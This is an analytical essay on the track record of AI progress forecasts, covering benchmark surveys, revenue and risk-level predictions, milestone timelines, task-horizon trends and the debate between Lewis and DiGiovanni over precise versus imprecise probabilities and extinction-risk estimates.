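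The best recent evidence comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, though rarely more than five years, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The last column below divides the predicted change by the actual change, both measured from the scores after o3 appeared.

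| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Predicted change as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

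A share between 0% and 200% means that the forecast was closer to the actual result than a forecast of no change would have been. The median forecasts met this standard on all five benchmarks, though only barely on SWE-Bench Verified. They were too low on four benchmarks, two of them by a tiny amount.

The near-perfect figure for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the record score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was close because these errors offset each other. The 24% score also came from OpenAI's own tests, whereas the question was settled by Epoch AI's tests, which usually give somewhat lower scores.

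Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed and ignored the trend. Others wrongly expected that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test to avoid scrutiny.

These figures don't show whether the respondents did better than they would have by extending the past trend. FrontierMath was only a few weeks old when the survey opened, and one model accounted for nearly all the growth in its scores. On RE-Bench, people who extrapolated past improvement reached different answers because they started from different data. Some RE-Bench forecasts were higher than about 1.82, the maximum its designers thought possible, probably because the forecasters had not checked. A fair trend baseline would need a rule, chosen before the results were known, for which scores to include and how to treat the maximum.

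About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, compared with 77% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. These results are far better than those from the first round of Steinhardt's experiment. But everyone answering a question is scored against the same outcome, so one surprising score can make hundreds of people look overconfident.

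Beliefs about the longer term again had little to do with accuracy. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected such machines later, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. The respondents who expected them by 2030 also forecast higher benchmark scores, but a person can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are weak evidence of when machines will do whole jobs.

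AI systems have continued to do better in mathematics contests than people expected. The systems that won gold at the 2025 Olympiad all failed its sixth problem. In a list of predictions for 2026, one forecaster gave solving the hardest problem of that year's contest as a low-end outcome, and *Hurtling through 2026* records that several systems got perfect scores in July. The same forecaster's high-end predictions included AI creating a text adventure as good as the best ones from a single paragraph of instructions, which had not happened. Two AI models helped judge that prediction, so the verdict is less independent than the Olympiad's marks.

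### Revenue, risk and public opinion

Forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The median respondent to AI Digest's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% confidence ranges contained it, the lowest share for any question that asked for ranges.

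The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, so the correction would have raised their forecasts to at most $19.2 billion. Their forecasts were too low mainly because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, faster than even this group of AI enthusiasts expected.

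Respondents made the opposite error on public opinion, overestimating how much it would change. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.45%. The result was about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a small round number.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question could not be scored. The Brier score for the three forecasts is (0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on each question. Someone who predicted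 no change with certainty would have scored 1. The largest error was on the weapons question, where respondents underestimated how much AI could help people without specialist training. Three questions are too few to support a strong conclusion, especially since one company decides the answers.

Forecasts of adoption have an even thinner record. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September of that year. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, judged in late 2025 that this had not happened, though it noted that the situation was complicated. Someone who correctly forecast the share of code written by AI could still be badly wrong about productivity. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of the company's committed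 code.

### Milestones and dates

Surveys that ask when AI will first do something have a different record. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded two surveys that the researcher Katja Grace sent to people who had published at leading AI conferences. In the 2016 survey, 352 respondents estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high school history essay or folding laundry. By 2023, AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median forecast and was late on six others. The experts correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay.

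The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, eight of them outside the experts' 90% ranges, and none came later. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. Three months after the survey closed, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Alexander's judges said reached five more milestones. The experts had expected those to take between four and ten years.

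The count of nine early milestones and no late ones overstates the bias. Alexander graded the survey in 2023, and all of its median dates were 2024 or later, so no milestone could yet be late. The misses outside the 90% ranges are better evidence, because a calibrated group would have had far fewer of them.

Alexander explains the contrast by suggesting that experts tend to name a distance into the future that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. If they always put moderately hard tasks six years away, they will look prescient only when progress happens to take about that long, and foolish if it takes six months. In the six years between the two surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if experts had always named the same distance, and not at all if they had kept to the same date. The wording of the question also affected the answers,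 since experts in the 2016 survey predicted that machines would be able to do every task better than people in 2061, but every occupation better only in 2138.

Metaculus forecasters also greatly changed their estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. On the easier of two popular questions, their estimate moved from 2055 to 2033 after the release of GPT-3, then later again, then much earlier in spring 2022. The last change followed papers that mostly confirmed what many people in the field already believed. The estimates can't be scored yet, but if the later ones are right, the earliest was decades off.

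Their record on ordinary yes-or-no questions is better. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 of these questions by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who used Laplace's rule of succession as the baseline. After *s* yes answers in *n* cases, the rule gives the next yes a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so three yes answers in ten cases give 4/12, or 33%. Metaculus beat this baseline by 0.88 points on 56 questions about AI and by 1.25 points on all questions, so its edge on AI was about 30% smaller. This may be because Metaculus asked harder questions about AI, such as whether Google would release a particular product by a particular month.

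### Task horizons and *AI 2027*

Forecasts of task horizons usually extrapolate METR's trend, so their errors come mostly from the trend. In late 2025, Redwood Research calculated that the trend implied a task horizon of 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and 3 hours at 80%, by the end of 2026. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025, the 50% figure implies a doubling time of about six months. The later estimates of 4 to 4.5 months suggest that the forecast growth was too slow. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, which it would hardly have needed to do if AI systems were still far below that. Because those measurements are unreliable, nobody can say how far off the forecast was.

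This forecast extrapolated the trend, so it could not have been more accurate than a trend extrapolation, but it was far more accurate than a forecast of no change would have been.

Forecasts of AI's wider impact have often erred the other way. The scenario *AI 2027* was too fast in its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded progress at 65% of the predicted pace, and later at 75%. At 75%, a step the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take 16 months, and at 65% it would take about 18. For a measure that rises in a straight line, a forecast that is too fast by this much is still more accurate than a forecast of no change. Nobody has published a comparison of the scenario with a simple trend on each of its measures, so it is unclear whether its detailed story added any accuracy.

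If METR's estimate of the recent speed-up in AI research is right, the group has since gone from predicting progress that was too fast to predicting progress that was too slow. Anyone who concluded from the first grading that the group is always too fast, and so lengthened its forecasts, would have made the second error worse.

Redwood Research also showed how to check a forecast before its date arrives. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", roughly a system with the abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood thought this about 6% likely and worked backwards from it to what should happen first. By June 2026, for example, AI should usually succeed at engineering tasks that take Anthropic's employees two weeks, or about 80 working hours. Redwood assumed that the task horizon on such work is half of METR's figure, so this would require a horizon of 160 hours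 on METR's scale, ten times what the trend predicted for six months later. But Redwood inferred these checkpoints itself, and Anthropic could fairly say that it never forecast them.

### Which baselines forecasters have beaten

The record looks very different from one kind of quantity to another:

| Quantity | Direction of error | Better than equal odds? | Better than no change? | Better than continued trend? |
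|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Far too slow in 2021–22, mixed since | Yes on MATH for 2023; unclear in the tournament | Yes, on all five in the 2025 survey | Unknown |
| Task horizons | Too slow | Unknown | Yes | No, since forecasters used the trend |
| AI companies' revenue | Too low by about half | Unknown | Yes | Slightly better than assuming a tripling |
| Adoption (share of code) | Too fast | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
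| OpenAI's risk levels | Too low on weapons | No, about level | Yes | Unknown |
| Public concern | Too high | Unknown | No | Unknown |

Several rows are based on a single forecast, and only the benchmark row includes more than one group of forecasters. The last column matters most for models of AI progress, and so far there is little evidence that forecasters' adjustments improve on the trend. The institute did make this comparison for the tournament and found no improvement, but most of the tournament's questions were about other subjects.

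Epoch AI thinks forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. The revenue question is a partial exception, because growth figures existed and many people used them, but growth sped up. Better data would help more with questions like public concern, where most respondents seem not to have had a trend in mind.

### Whether superforecasters' skill fails on AI

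Some AI researchers conclude from the tournament that superforecasters' opinions about AI deserve little or no weight. They argue that forecasters should be judged by their record on the subject in question, and that superforecasters' record on AI is bad. In 2023, Steinhardt ranked both groups of superforecasters he assessed below the AI experts, which supports this argument.

The strength of the tournament's evidence for the experts depends on how closely related the four AI results are. The experts gave the outcomes 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. If a single surprise caused all four, they would count as roughly one result, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by only about 3 to 1. The true figure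 is probably nearer 3 to 1, because general improvements in language models raised scores on everything. That is still a reason to prefer the experts' forecasts on the next benchmark, but it is weak support for their other views about AI.

A second reply is that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice. Good Judgment says that AI systems have not equalled its superforecasters in work for clients, despite their high scores on ForecastBench, though it adds that the sample is small. This reply doesn't excuse the superforecasters' errors in the tournament, where they were forecasting benchmark scores, but they might be more accurate about practical effects. The writer Dwarkesh Patel has remarked that AI becomes impressive as fast as the optimists expect and useful as slowly as the sceptics expect. AI revenue is evidence against this view, since it grew faster than even the optimistic respondents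 to AI Digest's survey predicted. But superforecasters did not take part in that survey as a group, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been.

The misses may also come from not following the field closely, which is easier to fix than poor judgement. The superforecasters who did not know about Minerva were already wrong about what current models could do when they made their forecasts. Metaculus forecasters, many of them generalists, matched or beat Steinhardt on the same benchmarks, and their final MATH forecast was too high. This suggests that forecasting skill can help on AI benchmarks when people keep up with the news, although Metaculus also attracts people with a special interest in AI.

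Scoring more forecasts would help to separate these explanations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. The Forecasting Research Institute has built an expert panel, LEAP, that answers questions about AI repeatedly, so researchers can see whether the experts correct their errors.

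The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. Some cover economic effects, such as how many people in rich countries are in the labour force. Another, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, covers spending on computing for the largest AI experiment. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. The experts will gain another factor of nine on the superforecasters if he does, but the superforecasters will gain a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91) if he doesn't, because both groups thought it unlikely.

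## Whether skill in one domain supports estimates in another

Nobody has a track record of forecasting when AI will take over a whole job, because it hasn't happened yet. Anyone who trusts an estimate of that date is partly relying on a record from another domain, such as geopolitics. Lewis (2023) argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that such records are some evidence of forecasting skill even on questions about the distant future.

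### Lewis's argument from geopolitics

Lewis starts from a choice between two charities. He is confident that a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, does more good in the short run than one to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. But saving lives may also change the size of the population, and through it economic growth and political stability, for a very long time. These later effects are probably larger than the ones anyone has measured, and they could be good or bad. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. Lewis thinks that people can make useful guesses about such effects anyway. Set out as premises, his argument is:

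1. People who give precise probabilities on hard geopolitical questions do better than chance.
2. They get those probabilities by weighing many uncertain considerations, and people estimate long-run consequences in much the same way.
3. A way of thinking that beats chance on some questions probably does at least a little better than chance on similar ones.

If the premises hold, a guess about long-run consequences is better than nothing. Lewis considers that enough, because a donor has to choose between two charities and any real information should decide the choice.

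His evidence for the first premise includes his own forecasts. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. He knew almost nothing about politics in the 27 countries and did no research. No country scheduled one, so his Brier score was 0.01, about the same as the median forecaster's. Over all his questions, he scored about 0.115 and the median forecaster about 0.16. Even the median forecaster had about 36% less error than someone who gave equal odds on every question would have had.

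Superforecasters' results suggest that their success is mostly not luck. According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting*, about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. If luck alone had decided who reached the top 2%, only about 2% would have stayed there. Some of this persistence may come from working in teams with other superforecasters, which ordinary forecasters did not do.

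But equal odds is an easy baseline to beat, and Lewis says his 10% came mostly from the base rate. Nobody has a base rate for whether economic growth makes the distant future better.

Lewis replies that forecasters often have to go beyond base rates. In early 2019, forecasters predicting whether Mick Mulvaney would last the year as White House chief of staff could look up staff turnover in past administrations or in Trump's. If reporters then wrote that his job was at risk, forecasters had to decide whether to raise their estimate of the chance that he would leave from 10% to 11% or to 67%. This meant guessing how reliable the anonymous sources were, how unhappy the president was, and how often such unhappiness leads to a dismissal. Lewis thinks that long-run consequences are harder to estimate, but that the task is not different in kind.

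Forecasters do make such judgements, but we can't tell from their overall scores how much these judgements contribute to their advantage. Much of the advantage may come from finding good comparison classes, the one principle in the Good Judgment Project's training that clearly correlated with accuracy. If so, less of it will carry over to questions that have no comparison class.

### Ranges of probability

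In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people do not always need a single number. He defends *imprecise probability*, which represents a belief by a set or range of probabilities without treating any one of them as the best.

Suppose someone wants to estimate the probability that a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe less likely. A pause could give safety researchers more time, but it could also help reckless developers catch up if only the careful ones obey it. After much thought, she can rule out very high and very low probabilities, but she has no reason to prefer any number between 40% and 70%. Her belief is the whole range, which differs from a best guess of 55% with wide error bars because she doesn't think 55% is better supported than 45%.

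The difference matters when she has to act. If a pause would do as much good if it worked as harm if it backfired, campaigning for it is worthwhile at 70% but not at 40%. Under *maximality*, the rule DiGiovanni starts from, she should prefer one option only if it is better for every probability in her range. Here the rule favors neither option, so she can decide on other grounds, such as moral duties that don't depend on distant consequences.

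Slight new evidence might move her range to 41–71%, and she would still have no verdict. Someone who started at exactly 50% would move to 51% and favour the pause. DiGiovanni thinks it unreasonable for so little evidence to settle such a confusing question. He admits that the ends of a range are also arbitrary, but prefers them to an arbitrary single number.

Lewis objects that ranges may never narrow as evidence comes in. Someone who knows nothing about a coin might start with a range of 0–100% for the chance of heads. That range can include the view of a person who is as sure of heads as if she had already seen a million of them. After 50 heads in 100 real tosses, this person would still put the chance of heads at 1,000,050/1,000,100, or more than 99.99%. The range can also include the view of someone equally sure of tails, so it stays almost as wide as before.

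One way out is to exclude views that are too stubborn. Suppose the range includes only views worth at most *s* imaginary tosses. After *k* heads in *n* real tosses, it becomes:

from *k* / (*n* + *s*) to (*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *s*)

With *s* = 10, 50 heads in 100 tosses give a range of 45–55%, while one head in two tosses gives 8–92%. The width is *s*/(*n* + *s*), so the range narrows as evidence accumulates. But nothing about the coin determines the right value of *s*, and Lewis thinks it looks ad hoc to pick beliefs according to how easily evidence will move them. He adds that on many long-run questions, people can expect so little evidence that even views mildly resistant to it would prevent them from ever reaching a verdict.

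Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, recommends giving one number and saying how *resilient* it is, meaning how little further thought or evidence would change it. A 50% estimate that a fair coin will land heads is very resilient, but a 50% estimate that it is before noon in an unfamiliar town is not, because a few seconds online would move it close to 0% or 100%. In his example, a forecaster who gives a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year could add that she expects five more hours of work to move her estimate by 6 percentage points. This gives readers her best guess, a warning not to rely on it too much, and some idea of whether more research would be worthwhile.

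Resilience and imprecision often lead to similar advice, such as doing more research before making an important decision. They differ when no more research is possible. Lewis would act on the 12%, however fragile it is. DiGiovanni thinks a person may have no best guess to act on, and that a number someone forces her to give is not what she believes.

### DiGiovanni's three replies

DiGiovanni answers the argument from geopolitics by pointing out that a range of probabilities is not a random guess, so beating random forecasts doesn't show that precise forecasts beat ranges.

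This is correct, but Lewis also has an argument about betting. Suppose someone had offered him even odds in 2017 on a bet that there would be no referendum. With a 10% chance of a referendum, each euro he bet would gain 80 cents on average. A person whose range was 5–60% could not tell whether to accept, because at 60% the bet would lose 20 cents on average. If she reasoned like this on every question, she would turn down many bets that ordinary forecasters could profit from. But a person whose range was 5–20% would accept this bet. The forecasting record therefore counts against very wide ranges on geopolitical questions, but not against ranges in general. DiGiovanni is willing to grant something like this, and moves on to whether the record is evidence about other domains.

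DiGiovanni's second reply is that nobody knows how far the skill transfers. Anyone who uses a geopolitical record to support an estimate of the distant future needs a belief about how similar the two kinds of forecasting are. He thinks this belief should itself be very imprecise, because there is no direct evidence that superforecasters are well calibrated about the distant future. Forecasts that far ahead may depend on long chains of causes without precedent, such as the effects of present choices on a civilisation that has built superintelligent AI.

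DiGiovanni also warns that intuitions can be worse than chance if people share a bias. He cites Tetlock's finding that random guesses beat undergraduates' forecasts, while Lewis cites later research by Mellers and colleagues in which untrained people beat chance. Beginners evidently do well on some sets of questions and badly on others, which supports DiGiovanni's warning. The 2022 tournament also supports it, because both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress on every benchmark.

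Critics of DiGiovanni answer that every forecast requires some transfer. Nobody has direct evidence that superforecasters are calibrated about 2028, but people reasonably expect those who did well in previous years to do well again. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* compares worries about cluelessness to radical scepticism, such as doubting that the external world exists. People who could believe only what they could prove to a determined sceptic would have to give up almost all their beliefs.

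The comparison is an effective reply to anyone who demands proof, but there is more evidence that geopolitical forecasting skill lasts from one year to the next than that it carries over to the consequences of advanced AI. Researchers have checked the first repeatedly, and the 70% figure comes from one of those checks. They have not been able to check the second. They could make partial checks, for example by testing whether people who forecast elections well also forecast AI companies' revenue well. Each success would narrow the gap between the questions on which skill has been shown and questions about the consequences of advanced AI.

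DiGiovanni's third reply is that even if forecasters' percentages contain useful information to two decimal places, this is no evidence that a third or fourth would too. The best evidence comes from Friedman and colleagues (2018), who rounded forecasts from the geopolitical tournament to test whether accuracy fell. According to Lewis's summary, rounding to seven levels made everyone's scores significantly worse, though typical forecasters lost only about 1%. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly worsened superforecasters' scores but not others', and rounding to the nearest 5% did not significantly worsen even superforecasters' scores.

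Lewis suspects that finer rounding also reduces accuracy, but too little to detect, and a calculation supports him. If a calibrated forecaster's probability moves by δ, her expected Brier score rises by δ². Rounding to steps of width *w* moves forecasts by up to *w*/2 in either direction, which raises the expected score by *w*²/12 on average if the forecasts are evenly spread. The last column below shows roughly how many independent forecasts would be needed to detect this increase for a calibrated forecaster with a Brier score of 0.15.

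| Rounding | Average cost in Brier score | Forecasts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal steps | 0.0017 | 1,400 |
| Nearest 10% | 0.0008 | 2,800 |
| Nearest 5% | 0.0002 | 11,000 |
| Nearest 1% | 0.000008 | 280,000 |

Failing to find that rounding to the nearest 5% makes forecasts worse is therefore weak evidence that it does no harm. But the same figures also support DiGiovanni's position, since hardly any track record is long enough to show that digits beyond whole percentages contain information. This matters most for rare events, where the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% could decide what someone should do. The tests, which Lewis himself calls weak evidence, also have little bearing on imprecise probability itself, because a forecast rounded to 40% is still a single number.

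DiGiovanni adds that small imprecisions build up when a decision depends on many estimates. Suppose a conclusion requires five things to happen, and each has a probability of 60–80% given the ones before it. The probability of all five then ranges from about 8% (0.6⁵) to about 33% (0.8⁵). Someone could have a fairly narrow range for every step and still be unable to say whether the conclusion is likely enough to act on.

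### Intuitive parameters in *AI 2027*

In 2025 the same disagreement came up in an online discussion of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One critic attacked the model's equations and complained that readers couldn't reproduce the intuitive estimates it relied on. Eli Lifland, who had helped build the model, replied that forecasts of artificial general intelligence are important and that nobody can include all the major factors without estimating several parameters by intuition. He thought it was still worth building such models and publishing the results, because a model makes the reasoning clearer than a vague explanation would. He added that intelligence analysts, superforecasters and prediction markets also use intuitive estimates, often with good results.

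DiGiovanni argued that needing intuition does not justify relying on it. Superforecasters can correct their intuitions because they regularly learn whether they were right, but people who forecast general AI get very little feedback on the events they care about, and they still disagree after long discussions. He therefore saw no reason to trust their intuitions to be very precise.

DiGiovanni's objection applies even to forecasts with wide error bars. A forecaster may say that general AI will arrive between 2027 and 2100, with a median of 2035. That median is still precise, and DiGiovanni doubted that anyone had grounds to prefer it to one a few years earlier or later. He thought a modeller who can't find a reason to favour 40 over 50 for some parameter should keep both values and everything between them.

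Another participant thought this would rule out probabilities for any unprecedented event. The participant argued that precedent is a matter of degree and that forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. DiGiovanni agreed about precedent and concluded that people should keep using probabilities but widen their ranges gradually as events become less like those in the record. He was willing to reject a median of 2060, for example, because he had followed AI research closely enough to trust his impression that progress was too fast for that. He would not have trusted the same impression from someone new to the subject.

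In the three-parameter formula, starting from a task horizon of 15 minutes, Jurkovic's central threshold for automating coding was about ten doublings away and Lifland's about sixteen. At 4.5 months per doubling, the waits would be 3.75 and 6 years. A forecaster who could not choose between the thresholds might average the two waits and report a median of just under 5 years. DiGiovanni would instead advise her to report a median somewhere between 3.75 and 6 years, with further uncertainty on either side, which would show readers how much her estimate depends on a choice she could not justify.

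Lifland agreed that nobody can determine these parameters precisely. He valued the model mainly as a framework for thinking about the question and a way to communicate his reasons. Much of the dispute is therefore about how readers will interpret a published number. A median presented as one person's best guess can still help someone who disagrees with it see which parameter causes the disagreement. But it would mislead a reader who assumes it has the same kind of support as an election forecast.

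Perhaps people should also postpone giving probabilities in some situations. DiGiovanni quotes an example from the pseudonymous writer Violet Hour, who imagines sitting at a poker table without knowing the rules, the cards in a deck or even what a card game is. It would be more sensible to find out what the game is first than to assign probabilities to whatever possibilities came to mind and choose the action with the highest expected value. An experienced player's probabilities are useful because she already knows which hands are possible.

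Many AI questions put forecasters closer to the experienced player's position. Someone forecasting a benchmark score, for example, knows the test, the rules and the possible range of scores. A forecaster who estimates the task horizon needed to automate AI research is closer to the beginner, since it is unclear whether any such threshold exists. But Lewis would say that even a beginner who must bet now is likely to guess slightly better than chance. Lewis quotes the economist Philip Trammell, who suggested that beating a random guess could take thousandths of a second of thought on some questions and thousands of years on others. Lewis takes forecasters' success with quick guesses as a sign that the time is usually short.

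Violet Hour also argues that a forecasting record would be stronger evidence in a new domain if people understood what made the forecasters accurate and had reason to think the same causes would matter there. People can make this case for forecasts of wars next year, because what led governments to fight in the past will probably matter again. The case is much weaker for forecasts of general AI, although scaling trends in computing give it some support.

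### Extinction probabilities and policy

In 2024, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor raised similar doubts about forecasts of existential risk from AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that researchers and companies may find such forecasts useful, but object to governments using them to justify burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download. They argue that a government owes the public an explanation for limiting its freedom, and that a forecaster's probability doesn't provide one.

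Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The most common is to count how often something has happened in similar cases, as car insurers do. Insurers can disagree about which drivers to count, but their estimates might differ by only about 20%. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and major accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

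With a reliable theory, forecasters can estimate the risk of an event that has never been recorded. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can extrapolate to larger impacts and use physics to estimate what size would be catastrophic. AI researchers have tried something similar by estimating how much computation the human brain performs and assuming that general AI would need about as much. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much less reliable than those about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were correct, researchers could not infer from them whether people could keep control of the resulting AI.

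This leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which varies widely from one forecaster to another. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. In their written explanations, the forecasters mostly speculated informally about what a powerful AI might do, without using a quantitative model.

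Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks, because doing so barely changes the forecaster's score. They imagine two forecasters whose questions have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same, except that she answers 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

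The trillion figure depends on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that much of the gap between their scores comes from which questions each one got. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%. About 80,000 questions would then be enough, including about 800 on such rare events. Checking calibration takes even fewer. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, that is evidence that their estimates are too high, because the chance of this happening if they were right is only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

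Overestimating rare risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor claim, at least where there are many similar risks to forecast. Extinction isn't such a case, so a forecaster's record on earthquakes or bank failures would support an estimate of extinction risk from AI only if the same habits carried over. It would also take far more questions to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred thousand from one in a million.

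They suspect that published estimates are too high, because people may go into AI research believing the technology will transform the world, and because the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about AI. They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to choose a number near the top of their range, since it heavily penalizes a forecast of nearly zero if the event happens. This argument is less convincing. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the risk is 1% or one in a million, her beliefs imply a probability of about 0.5%, the average of the two. That is half the higher number and about 5,000 times the lower one, but it does not exaggerate the risk as she sees it.

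Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus but was giving her own views, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argued that everyone who discusses policy makes claims about the future, and that people understand words such as "unlikely" very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

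She gives an example of two people who disagree about the risk of extinction. One puts it at one in a million and the other at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which the first thinks is 1% likely and the second 80%. After such an attack, the first would raise the estimate to one in a thousand, while the second, who had expected something like it, would go up only to 10.2%. Comparing their forecasts identifies an event that would bring their estimates closer together, from a factor of 100,000 apart to about 100.

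Stating the estimates as numbers rather than words also exposes a mistake in the example. If the first person gives the attack a 1% chance, and extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance after it, his estimates imply at least a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, which is ten times his original figure. People can find inconsistencies like this even when they cannot check which estimate is right.

Hickman also values forecasts for tracking how opinions change. On Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. Some newspaper articles from that period said Russia would not invade. This is a single, favourable case. Because wars have many precedents, it supports geopolitical forecasts more than forecasts of extinction.

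She also suggests trusting people's views on AI risk less if AI progress keeps surprising them. This would be a good way to use questions that resolve soon to judge long-run views if short-run accuracy went with particular long-run views, but in the 2022 tournament accuracy was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about risks by 2100. She and her opponents mostly agree about milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone with a good record of predicting AI milestones is likely to predict later ones well, and they would welcome more forecasts of AI's economic effects. They mainly worry that the milestones are too easy. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number, but only because the question defined parity by performance on exams.

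Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a political principle and not evidence of how large the risk is. Someone who thinks governments should prevent disasters before the evidence is complete could put the burden on AI companies.

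Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. DiGiovanni uses a similar rule for imprecise probabilities, requiring an option to be better under every probability in the range. Englander would also require the policies to do good if the risk is high. Hickman asks what range Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. The answer could decide the policy, because measures that are adequate for a risk of one in a million may be far too weak for a risk of 10%.

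## How to judge a parameter in a model of AI progress

The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, and a reader can judge them one at a time. The six steps below are this reference's own synthesis of the evidence on forecasting, and nobody has tested whether following them improves estimates.

### Six steps

1. Restate the parameter as something people could observe. Wording can change an answer a great deal. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey taken after the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. They gave 3.8% to a year in which the world economy is at least 15% larger than in any earlier year. Yet in the tournament itself, their median date for an AI that passes four specified tests was 2060.

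2. Find scored forecasts of that kind of quantity. A long series of measurements shows how a quantity has behaved, but not whether anyone could have predicted it.

3. Match the forecast horizon. Experts kept their edge on nuclear proliferation for 25 years, while forecasts of borders lost most of theirs, so a one-year record can't simply be stretched to ten.

4. Check which baseline the forecasters beat. For anything that grows, the baseline that matters is a continued trend.

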